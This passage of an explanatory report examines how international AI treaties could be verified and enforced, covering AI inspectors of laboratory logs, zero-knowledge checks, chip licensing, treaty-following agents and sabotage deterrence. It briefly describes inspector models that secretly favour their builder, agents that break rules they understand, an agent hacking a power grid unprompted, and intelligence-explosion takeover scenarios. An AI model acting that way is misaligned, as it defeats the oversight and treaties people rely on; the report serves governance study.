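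The hashes would stop the laboratory from rewriting its logs for the inspection, but it could still plan the deception in advance. To make this harder, the two governments could approve several different models and, once the laboratory had committed to its logs, draw lots to choose which model would read them. A cheating laboratory would then need logs that fooled all the models. The agreement could also require logs in a fixed format with little free text, which would leave the laboratory less room to persuade the model.

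### Does the answer reveal anything more?

A choice among three answers carries at most about 1.6 bits of information. If the inspector answered one question a week for ten years, its answers could carry about 820 bits, or roughly 100 characters of text. That is far too little to smuggle out a model, but a few answers might reveal one important fact, such as whether the laboratory had used a particular method. Both governments would have to agree on each question in advance, so that neither could ask about anything outside the treaty.

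The time a model takes to answer can also reveal information, so Duddu and He made every answer the same length before it left the model. Power use and radio signals are harder to control. Shumailov and colleagues expect attackers to exploit such signals, and neither paper claims to prevent this. Under a treaty, the building's guards and shielding would have to stop attackers from reading these signals.

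### Can the check be zero-knowledge?

If a zero-knowledge check like the warhead test with preloaded bubbles were possible here, the laboratory could prove that it had run the tests without exposing the logs to China's equipment. But *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method works for every check that must consult an outside source of answers, such as a doctor, a laboratory experiment or the web.

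One example is a company that tells a buyer it has a molecule that passes a series of laboratory tests, but will not reveal the molecule's structure. A dishonest company could pick a molecule at random and send exactly the messages that an honest company would send if that molecule had passed. The buyer can expose the fraud only by running the real tests on that molecule, which requires learning its structure. Any method that reliably catches the fraud therefore reveals the secret.

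The result also covers debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. If both systems know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only the honest one knows it, Chiesa and colleagues show that no general method can keep the secret from the other side.

Their proof uses an idealised judge whose answers are random, so it does not rule out zero-knowledge methods for particular checks. Such methods already exist for ordinary calculations, so they could be used to check hashes, dates and counts in the worked case. Judgements, such as whether the testers made a serious effort, are harder to check this way.

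Chiesa and colleagues also found a way round the problem. If the judge digitally signs each answer, a zero-knowledge proof becomes possible for every such check. In the worked case, the AI inspector could sign a statement about each test, and the laboratory could prove to China that it held all the required ones. But the judge still has to see the logs, sign only genuine answers and keep its signing key secret. The governments would still need to trust the machine that ran the inspector, though China would no longer need to handle the evidence.

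### Comparing the remedies

This example assumes 500 inspections a year, in ten of which the laboratory skipped a test. Each AI inspector wrongly fails 2 per cent of honest laboratories and wrongly passes 10 per cent of dishonest ones. The example also makes the optimistic assumption that people who review a case always get it right.

| Arrangement | Honest laboratories wrongly failed | Violations missed | Cases that people review |
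|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| One model, with people reviewing every "no" | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Two models, with people settling disagreements | 0.2 | 0.1 | 21 |
| The same, if the models share half their errors | 5 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Two models that share half their errors, with people settling disagreements and reviewing every "no" | 0 | 0.5 | 24 |

The two models catch each other's mistakes only if they make different ones, and models trained on much the same public text may make the same ones. Human review prevents false accusations but doesn't catch violations that every model has missed. Using both remedies, as in the last row, is better than using either alone, and people would see the logs in only about 5 per cent of inspections.

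These figures assume honest models. Using one model from each side appeals to governments because each can trust its own, and it resembles the mutual inspections in most treaties between two states. But if each model secretly favored the country that built it, the American model would always pass an American laboratory and the Chinese model would always fail it. The models would disagree on every case and send it to human reviewers, so the AI would achieve nothing. China would even have a reason to build an overly suspicious model, since each disagreement would let human reviewers see American logs.

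A jointly built model would address the loyalty problem more directly, because both sides could examine all its training data, which was the check that worked best for Lamerton and Roger. They could train it in the jointly checked data centre that *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends. But the governments would have to share some of their knowledge of how to train models or accept a weaker inspector. An existing open-weight model would be cheaper, and both sides could study it for as long as they liked, but they might not have seen its training data, and a dishonest laboratory could practise getting past it.

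Human reviewers would need to check the logs themselves rather than rely on the AI inspector's explanation. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, so reading a model's reasoning may be becoming a less reliable way to check its conclusions. The reviewers' nationality matters too. Uppsala University (2026) argues that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Even neutral reviewers would remember what they read, though, which is the problem the AI inspector was meant to solve.

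The agreement could therefore cap the number of reviews that each side's model can trigger, as the INF Treaty capped short-notice inspections. In the example, a cap of 40 a year would leave room for the 24 expected cases. A model that failed every laboratory would use up its allowance early, and its government would be unable to pursue a real suspicion until the following year.

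## What happens after a violation is found, and could an AI enforce the rules?

Suppose an AI inspector reports that an American laboratory skipped a required safety test, and human reviewers from the United States and China agree. China still has to decide how to respond. Fred Iklé's *After Detection – What?* (1961) raised this problem for nuclear arms control. A government considering cheating cares about what will happen if it is caught, so detection deters only if a response follows.

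In the earlier example, a state gains 10 units from successful cheating and loses 30 if others punish it. Let p be the chance that they detect the cheating and r the chance that they respond once they know. If they do nothing, the cheat keeps its gain, so cheating is worth:

10 × (1 − p × r) − 30 × p × r = 10 − 40 × p × r

If p is 90 per cent and r is 20 per cent, cheating is worth 2.8 units to the state. Perfect detection would lower this only to 2. Raising r to 30 per cent while p stays at 90 per cent lowers it to −0.8, so the state does better by complying.

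Governments hold back from responding to violations because they could lose trade or risk war. They may also disagree about whether there was a violation. In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23s, a Soviet missile that the INF Treaty banned. Moscow said it had handed them over before the treaty and no longer possessed them. American officials found that each missile had a connecting section that would let it carry a nuclear warhead, but this did not settle who "possessed" it. DeSutter (2009), who ran the US State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, concludes that even very intrusive inspections do little good if policymakers cannot decide whether an activity is allowed.

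### Iran: good monitoring, no agreed response

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* lists it among the agreements that were not formal treaties. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep no more than 300 kg of it for 15 years, and the other countries lifted sanctions. Iran also accepted more monitoring than any other country under IAEA safeguards. Instruments measured enrichment inside the plants, and inspectors watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, an eight-member commission could order it by five votes, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a visit. The process could take at most 24 days. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough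 uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

The negotiators also designed a penalty that no veto could stop, which diplomats called "snapback". Any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

The deal had no comparable penalty for the United States. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran waited a year and then broke the limits one by one. Inspectors promptly reported these breaches, most of which Iran announced itself. In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, but most of the Security Council argued that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal.

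Iran then reduced the IAEA's access. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras, and the agency could no longer determine how many centrifuges Iran had made. The agency could still measure the uranium at declared plants. By mid-June 2025 it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent, which contains more than ten significant quantities.

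On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck the plants at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Britain, France and Germany started the "snapback" process for restoring UN sanctions on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. Iran had agreed in September on steps to resume inspections, but declared that arrangement void in November. In 2026 the IAEA still could not verify Iran's highly enriched uranium.

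Monitoring confirmed Iran's compliance while it lasted and later gave other governments accurate warning of the breaches, but it could not keep the United States in the deal or bring Iran back into it. The strikes damaged the plants but also meant that inspectors no longer knew where the most dangerous material was.

### An AI that recommends

An AI adviser could assemble the evidence, compare the case with earlier ones and estimate the drawbacks of each response, leaving the choice to political leaders. Such an adviser would have changed little in Iran, where governments mostly agreed on the facts and disagreed about what to do. It might have helped more with the SS-23 missiles, where the dispute was about how to interpret a clause. But if each government used its own adviser, each would probably receive an interpretation that suited it.

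The two sides could reduce such disputes by agreeing in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the response will be, as they would in the US-China agreement that Daley imagines in War on the Rocks. An AI adviser cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists, which Daley says is also true of verification.

### An AI whose finding triggers a penalty

Once governments have agreed on the penalties, they could let an AI system's finding trigger them. This would raise r, because no leader would have to choose to act. It would also speed up the response, which matters more for AI than for uranium. The table shows how much of a forbidden training run of 10²⁶ operations a state could finish before a response stopped it, if inspectors detected the run at its start.

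| Time to respond | With 10,000 H100 chips | With 100,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 1 day | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1 week | 6% | 60% |
| 30 days | 26% | Finished on day 12 |

The 30-day snapback process for restoring UN sanctions was adequate for Iran, but a state training a model on a large computing cluster would already have the model by the time the same process led to penalties.

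The argument against automatic penalties is that they would punish states for false alarms. In the earlier example of 500 inspections a year, a single AI inspector failed 19 laboratories, ten of which were honest. If each failure triggered sanctions, more than half of the sanctions would fall on states that had kept the agreement. A government wrongly sanctioned twice might leave the agreement.

The size of the penalty could therefore depend on how certain the finding is and how easily the penalty can be undone. An AI finding might pause one suspicious cluster for 48 hours while people examined the evidence, with sanctions only if they confirmed the finding. With ten false alarms a year, honest laboratories would lose a total of 20 days of computing a year. A state that intended to cheat could try to delay sanctions by disputing the evidence, but its cluster would be idle during the dispute.

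Automatic penalties could also trigger each other. Suppose an American system pauses a Chinese cluster by mistake. A Chinese system might classify the pause as an American breach and impose its own restriction, and the American system might react to that, all before any official had read the first report. Automated trading programs reacting to one another contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists machine speed, arms racing and miscalculation as ways that AI could make people more likely to choose war, though it predicts that no government will let a machine decide on a nuclear launch.

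Competition may still push governments towards automation. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the incentive for speed will eventually push humans out of military decisions. He also describes a dilemma in controlling nuclear weapons, which must always work when a leader authorises their use and never work without that authorisation. Automatic penalties pose the same problem, since they must always follow a real violation and never a false alarm.

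An AI finding also has no legal force by itself. Banks freeze a country's money because national laws require it, and under the UN Charter only the Security Council can order every member to impose sanctions. States would have to write the AI's role into a treaty and then into their own laws, and a powerful state could repeal those laws when a finding went against it. Snapback formally bypassed the veto, but Russia and China still decided whether to enforce the sanctions on their own territory.

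### Chips that need a renewed licence

A penalty would be harder to ignore if it were built into the hardware. Under a proposal called offline licensing, each AI chip would contain a counter and a lock, and would run only with a valid licence, a short digital message whose signature the chip can check itself. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner installed a new one. Nobody would need to reach the chip over the internet to turn it off, so even a stolen or hidden chip would eventually stop.

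Chip licences that expire have the same advantage as snapback, because the penalty takes effect unless somebody acts to prevent it. A government that suspected a violation would only have to withhold its signature. But as the table shows, 100,000 chips licensed for 30 days could complete a forbidden run before their licences expired. Licences would work better if they covered a fixed number of operations instead of a period of time, because operators of large clusters would then have to renew them more often.

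It is hard to decide who should sign the licences. If the United States signed alone, every licensed data centre in China would depend on American goodwill. If both governments had to sign, either could shut down the other's banks and hospitals over an unrelated quarrel. Requiring signatures from any two of three parties, with a neutral body as the third, would prevent this but make the neutral body a target for bribery and spying. Someone who stole the signing keys could license forbidden work, and a fault in the system could stop chips around the world at once.

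The system would not cover existing chips without the lock or chips that a state designed and made for itself. A state could also try to remove the lock, and protection against this is still years away. Scher and colleagues would develop tamper-resistant controls on chips for a different reason, because finer control would permit more harmless uses with fewer inspections. They would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips.

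### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

The methods above punish or interrupt a violation. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that would refuse to commit one. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and governments may soon use many of them for intelligence, logistics and military work. A treaty-following agent would obey its government unless an order, or a step needed to carry it out, would breach a treaty the government had chosen for the agent to follow. Developers would train it with methods similar to those AI companies already use to make models follow a written list of principles.

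The treaty might forbid AI agents from attacking a rival's power grid, helping with a coup or carrying out uncontrollably fast AI research. If an officer ordered an agent to break into the grid's control system, the agent would compare the order with the treaty and refuse it, but still do the officer's other work.

A state would accept this limit mainly because its rival would accept it too. The proposal is meant to ease three problems that make agreements about AI agents hard to reach. First, checking a government's orders to its agents would expose its secrets, but nobody would need to read the orders if the agents reliably refused forbidden ones. Second, a leading country might promise to share the benefits of AI and later change its mind, but a treaty could require its agents to keep delivering them. Third, an agent might find a loophole that its government never intended to use, and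 the limit would give the state some protection against that embarrassment.

A rule inside the agent would also partly answer a complaint from NIPP, an American security think tank. NIPP argues that China wants AI treaties because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and laws would make Americans comply. Its claim about Beijing's intentions is hard to test, but the two legal systems do differ, and the rule would restrain even a government that no court could.

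The agent would be the first interpreter of the treaty. It could apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement under which a treaty's words are read in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. But agents could still disagree. If an agency ordered an agent to map a rival's power grid, one agent might call this ordinary spying, which the treaty allows, while another might call it preparation for an attack. The treaty could instead set its own rules of interpretation and create a body of arbitrators to settle such cases. Arbitrators may take months to decide something an agent decides in seconds, so the treaty would also have to specify what an agent does when it is unsure. If the agent refused to act whenever there was a dispute, a rival could paralyse it by raising disputes.

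*Treaty-Following AI* also considers who is responsible when an agent breaches the treaty anyway. It favours extending the existing international rules on state responsibility so that the agent's acts count as acts of the state that deployed it. Giving agents legal personality instead would be unnecessary and might be harmful, because a state could disown the agent and escape the consequences.

The article presents the scheme as promising only if the technical and legal problems can be solved, and two of them are serious. First, an AI can understand a rule and still break it, as the models in UK AISI's tests showed. Second, a government could give a forbidden order to a human, or to another agent without the limit. Its rival would have to confirm that every agent in the secret network was the agreed version, which is the same problem as checking a data centre, but inside an intelligence service.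 The proposal would therefore work best where both sides can see the agents, as in trade or shared projects, and worst for secret operations.

### Shulman's argument

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman examined how arms control for software as intelligent as people would differ from arms control for nuclear weapons. In an "intelligence explosion", AI systems design better AI systems too quickly for people to deliberate or supervise. Later researchers credit Shulman's paper with suggesting that early AI systems could search mass surveillance data to make sure nobody was building more advanced ones, in which case AI would make an agreement easier to check as well as more necessary.

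In a 2011 summary, Shulman and Armstrong argue that an AI treaty would be harder to enforce than a nuclear one. States can punish a nuclear violation after the fact, but a secret intelligence explosion could leave the violator strong enough to withstand any later sanctions. If AI made research 20 times faster, for example, a lead of six months would become ten years of progress at the old speed. They think such a gap might let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals. They also think states have stronger reasons to agree on AI than they had on nuclear weapons, because an accident during development could harm every country, including the winner.

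Shulman and Armstrong suggest two solutions. The gains from an agreement might be large enough for states to accept very intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers. Or early AI systems might give some powers a decisive advantage, which those powers could use to enforce safety rules on everyone and slow the later steps in AI development. That would solve Iklé's problem because nobody could resist, but they warn that a national monopoly could also become permanent totalitarianism.

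Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a form of enforcement that rivals could share. It assumes software copies of human minds, which nobody has made. Each state would test one mind thoroughly for loyalty, save it, and make as many copies as it needed. Mixed teams of both states' copies would then inspect everyone for violations and enforce the treaty:

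- The team would run inside a program whose code anyone could read and which protected the team from tampering.
- Every member would see the same evidence and have its own way to alert the world.
- Messages out would be short, to prevent codes, and public.
- The operators would regularly return the copies to their saved state, so they would forget what they had seen.

Under Shulman's scheme, a state could let inspection teams look anywhere without giving its rival information for an attack. The AI inspector in the sealed facility works on the same principle. Today's models are easy to copy and reset, but they lack the trusted loyalty that the scheme assumes. Shulman also points out that a police force of identical, loyal copies could watch every resident, which could protect a liberal constitution or an appalling dictatorship.

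### Sanctions and sabotage

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on older kinds of penalty. Its coalition would impose economic sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on AI chips and the equipment that makes them. If those failed, the coalition would disrupt the forbidden project. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, Scher lists destroying infrastructure as a possible measure.

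Most of these penalties are suited to use against countries that depend on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would fail within perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. The United States and China could each block action in the agreement's council, so the main penalty for either would be that the other resumed its own development. That would deter violations only while neither country was far ahead.

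Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would rely on the threat of sabotage, which needs no treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance by building AI far beyond human ability, its rivals would damage the project, perhaps by cyberattack at first and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would try. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, notes that the theory depends on states being able to detect such attempts as well as deter them.

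A threat to attack a data centre is more credible if the rival making it fears what the AI developed there could do. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even a superintelligent system would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal. A state can disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, and an attack with swarms of tiny drones would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. If so, a rival has less reason to risk war over a data centre, and its threat is less credible. Shulman and Armstrong, however, think a large enough lead could allow a state to disarm nuclear powers, which would make the threat more credible. A sudden breakthrough might also leave a rival no time to act, though IAPS would find that surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

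Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and Iran replaced them. Neither Stuxnet nor the 2025 strikes put Iran under a lasting limit. Unlike Iran, China could retaliate against the United States with nuclear weapons, so an attack on a Chinese data centre after a false alarm would be far more dangerous than ten mistaken 48-hour pauses.

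## Under what conditions would governments accept AI-based verification?

A government has to let inspectors in before they can find a violation. Access was one sticking point in the 1963 test-ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, according to Daley. Inspections would have settled whether doubtful tremors were nuclear tests or earthquakes, but they would also have given inspectors a chance to spy.

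Seismic data alone could not settle whether three or seven inspections a year were enough, because the answer also depended on how much exposure would hurt a cheat. Suppose, for illustration, that instruments cannot identify the cause of 50 tremors a year in the Soviet Union, and that five of them are secret tests. If inspectors pick tremors at random, three visits have a 28 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven visits have a 55 per cent chance. A government that would gain 10 units by cheating undetected and lose 30 if caught should give up once the chance of exposure passes 25 per cent, so three visits would be enough. If it would lose only 10 units, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and three visits would be too few but seven would be enough.

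### Who decides what is adequate?

Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, on which Daley draws, makes the same point about the whole test-ban dispute. Instruments' detection limits and measurable false-alarm rates narrow the range of reasonable opinion, and political leaders then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

Some governments also exploit uncertainty about whether cheating can be detected. A state can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which is known as decoupling. In 1966 the United States exploded a small nuclear device in a cavity left by an earlier test, and the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been without the cavity. But a state trying to cheat would also need suitable rock, a way to dig the cavity unnoticed and a way to keep radioactive gas from escaping. Opponents of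 a test ban assumed that a state could manage all this and called the treaty unverifiable, while supporters stressed how much could go wrong. Both sides used sound physics, but physics could not settle how much certainty the treaty should require.

Daley expects the same contest over any limit on the computing power used to train AI. Negotiators would have to settle how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to catch, how quickly, and with what probability. Some objections would expose real flaws, while others would be what Daley calls killer amendments, demands that look like engineering requirements but are meant to prevent an agreement.

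Joint testing can make such arguments less heated. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from both Cold War blocs worked out how to share and analyse earthquake data. They ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. Governments started negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests only in 1994, and when they finished two years later, they based its verification system on concepts the group had already tested.

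The group's experience shows that technical work can come before political agreement, but not that it resolves political disputes. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, and opponents again argued that the United States could not verify it. Daley adds that an AI counterpart would have to take less than 20 years, and that the seismologists worked within existing arms control institutions.

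### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley's main claim is that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying limits what inspectors may see. The limits leave doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

Better AI analysis speeds up this cycle. Software that finds a forbidden training run in a data centre's records might also reveal how reliable the country's chips are. A cautious government also has to consider what a rival could learn from the same records in ten years, with better software.

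In the earlier inspection example, an agreement could work if the chance of detection was between 25 and 40 per cent. Deterring cheating takes at least 25 per cent, and above 40 per cent inspectors would learn enough secrets to tempt their own government to attack. The table follows that example through Daley's cycle, and the changes it shows are invented.

| Change, added step by step | Lowest acceptable chance of detection | Highest acceptable chance of detection | Is agreement possible? |
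|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | 40% | Yes |
| New software raises detection by half and doubles the secrets learned from the same access | 25% | 30% | Barely |
| Legislators in the inspecting state demand stronger proof | 35% | 30% | No |
| New equipment halves the secrets that inspectors learn | 35% | 60% | Yes |

The software in the second row inspects better by any technical measure, but it makes agreement harder because it improves spying more than it improves detecting violations.

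The last row corresponds to the remedy Daley calls filterability. The equipment itself should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, because a promise that inspectors will ignore unrelated secrets is not enough. The inspected state should also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would test how much secret information leaks when a rival asks many questions over several years and combines the answers with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six small verification tasks, but nobody has done so for a whole agreement facing a hostile state.

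Daley would also have experts attack the system. Rules agreed in advance would set which kinds of cheating to test, who pays, and how other teams repeat the work. A panel that both sides trust would keep the evasion methods secret and publish its conclusions with their margins of error. Opponents who claimed that the agreement was unverifiable would then have to respond to test results. AI companies, chipmakers, cloud providers and government agencies could begin with separate national exercises, run in short cycles and revised as the technology changes.

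Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it. Checking that a filter works is itself a kind of monitoring, and the panel helps only if both governments believe it.

### Seven conditions, tested on past agreements

Past negotiations suggest seven conditions under which rivals accept verification. The table applies them to two treaties that rivals accepted, a draft that failed, a deal that collapsed after three years, and the United States and China on AI today.

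| Condition | Missile treaty (INF), 1987 | Chemical weapons ban, 1997 | Draft protocol on germ weapons, 2001 | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | US and China on AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fear of the outcome | Yes | Yes | Weak | Partly | Partly |
| No decisive gain from cheating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Protection of secrets | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Not yet |
| Reciprocity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Possible |
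| Domestic support | Yes | Yes | Not in the US | Not in the US | Weak |
| Tested methods | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only in laboratories |
| Agreed response | No | Weak | Weak | Against Iran only | No |

Domestic support separates the successes from the failures more clearly than any other condition, although the table was filled in with knowledge of how each case ended, and several entries are open to argument. The US Senate approved the missile treaty by 93 votes to 5 and the chemical weapons ban, whose inspection rules the chemical industry had helped to write, by 74 to 26. Drug companies opposed the 2001 protocol. A majority of both houses of Congress opposed the Iran deal, so President Obama never submitted it as a treaty, and his successor could leave it without congressional approval.

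An agreed response to violations seems less important than reciprocity for getting governments to sign a treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty listed no penalties, but it let the United States and the Soviet Union each station inspectors at one of the other's factories. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a cleverly designed penalty, but it applied only to Iran, so it was not reciprocal.

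Fear of what could happen without a deal can make governments accept a smaller one when they cannot agree on inspections. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war in October 1962, and radioactive fallout from nuclear tests was alarming people in many countries. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water because each side could detect these without visiting the other. President Kennedy still had to win over his generals by promising to continue underground testing and improve detection.

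Tested equipment is not enough without political will. Neither Washington nor Moscow ever used the system their engineers developed for checking plutonium from dismantled weapons. But without tests, the owner of a secret has only a rival's word that a device will not leak it. Most verification methods for data centres have been tested only in simulations and on single chips, so a government that wanted an AI agreement now could not responsibly rely on them.

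The strongest sceptical argument depends on whether cheating on an AI agreement could bring a decisive gain, which is the most disputed entry in the table.

### What the United States, China and Russia have agreed to

American and Chinese leaders have talked about AI for several years without agreeing on any verification. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments said they would open official talks on AI (*China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*, The Standard). They held the first round by September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

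The September summit in Washington named these talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and also produced the promise of an incident channel. The White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". Neither that description nor *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions limits or inspections.

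The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power network on its own, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what would count as an incident (a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash) and who would answer on each side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped that the November talks would also cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected more dialogue but called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

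The Shenzhen summit on 19 November supported Chan's view. The Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, from iDNES.cz, says that Trump afterwards called safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" a good thing, but said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. No written statement included the understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the same gathering, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington had tightened its controls on chip technology days earlier and that Beijing was threatening countermeasures.

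China's government is warmer towards international rules, at least in principle. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai, in July 2025, and Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn, according to Reuters' *Xi pushes for global AI watchdog at APEC* (2025). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Chinese account in which Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should keep AI under human control. But Beijing objects to what it calls closed and exclusive groupings. VOA reported that a Chinese spokesperson repeated this objection when the United States and nine partners signed a pact to protect AI supply chains days before the summit. An agreement that relied on American allies to track chips would probably meet the same objection.

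President Vladimir Putin has called for the world to work out rules for AI in good time, according to RT's *Путин* (2026), a Russian state media report. But at a Moscow conference on 26 November, he stressed independence. TASS's *IN BRIEF*, a summary from another state agency, quotes him warning against excessive bans and expressing fear that foreigners could press "a button" and shut down Russia's systems. A government with that fear is unlikely to accept chips that need a foreign signature to keep running.

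### Could the White House accord supply the evidence?

IAEA inspectors start from accounts that each government already collects from its own nuclear plants. Neither the US nor the Chinese government collects anything comparable from its AI companies. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Project Syndicate) that this gap would leave even the incident channel short of information. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and the main federal testing body has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has far more power over its companies, but several agencies share the work, and many of the best technical experts are at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

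The nearest American substitute is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking into other systems
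- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
- work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary. It names no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), sets no deadlines, and does not require companies to report to regulators (Lee and Hedlin). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". According to the text, it may make sense to turn the promises into law later.

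For a treaty, the outside auditors are the most useful part, even though a Chinese government could not rely on an auditor who answers to an American company's board. Auditors would need records of what a company trained and tested, and they would learn which of those records are easy to falsify. States could later agree to give the same records to an inspector they all trust. That inspector will have much less to work with if each company keeps different records in its own way.

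American politicians disagree about how far to restrict AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Koonin (2026) points out in *Regulating AI Development* that the administration's June order lets companies share their models with federal evaluators but, under its own terms, must not be read as authorising compulsory licences.

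### "No IAEA for AI"

Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former US energy official, thinks governments can regulate how people use AI but not how the world develops it. Nuclear programmes need enrichment plants and reactors that outsiders can detect. Biological weapons leave fainter traces, such as suspicious DNA orders, large animal trials or a sudden campaign to vaccinate the attacker's own population. Koonin argues that AI leaves no equivalent traces. A rented computing cluster looks the same whether it is training a model with 70 billion parameters or forecasting the weather, and anyone with a credit card can rent one.

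Koonin's argument is a good one against trying to control every AI model. It is weaker against a rule on the largest training runs, which need buildings that satellites can find, so the claim that there is "no facility to inspect" is wrong about those runs. But the argument gets stronger as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed, because a rented cluster then becomes a more realistic threat.

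Koonin also doubts that states would keep their promises. Governments signed climate agreements in Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, then missed or revised their targets when they faced the costs. They would be more tempted to break an AI agreement, because a state that held back could lose military power as well as money. But the climate comparison leaves out how rivals respond. A country that exceeds its emissions target harms everyone slightly, so no other country has much reason to retaliate. A secret training run would threaten one rival in particular, and that rival could resume its own training. The United States and the Soviet Union could each respond to the other's violations in kind, which helped them keep limits on their missiles for decades.

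The third objection is that limits on AI could deprive voters of better cancer diagnosis, higher crop yields and new medicines, whereas most people would notice no loss from giving up nuclear weapons. Doctors, farmers and software developers would lobby against the limits, which would be a serious problem for a pause lasting decades. An agreement that only required countries to declare large training runs in advance would not take away these benefits.

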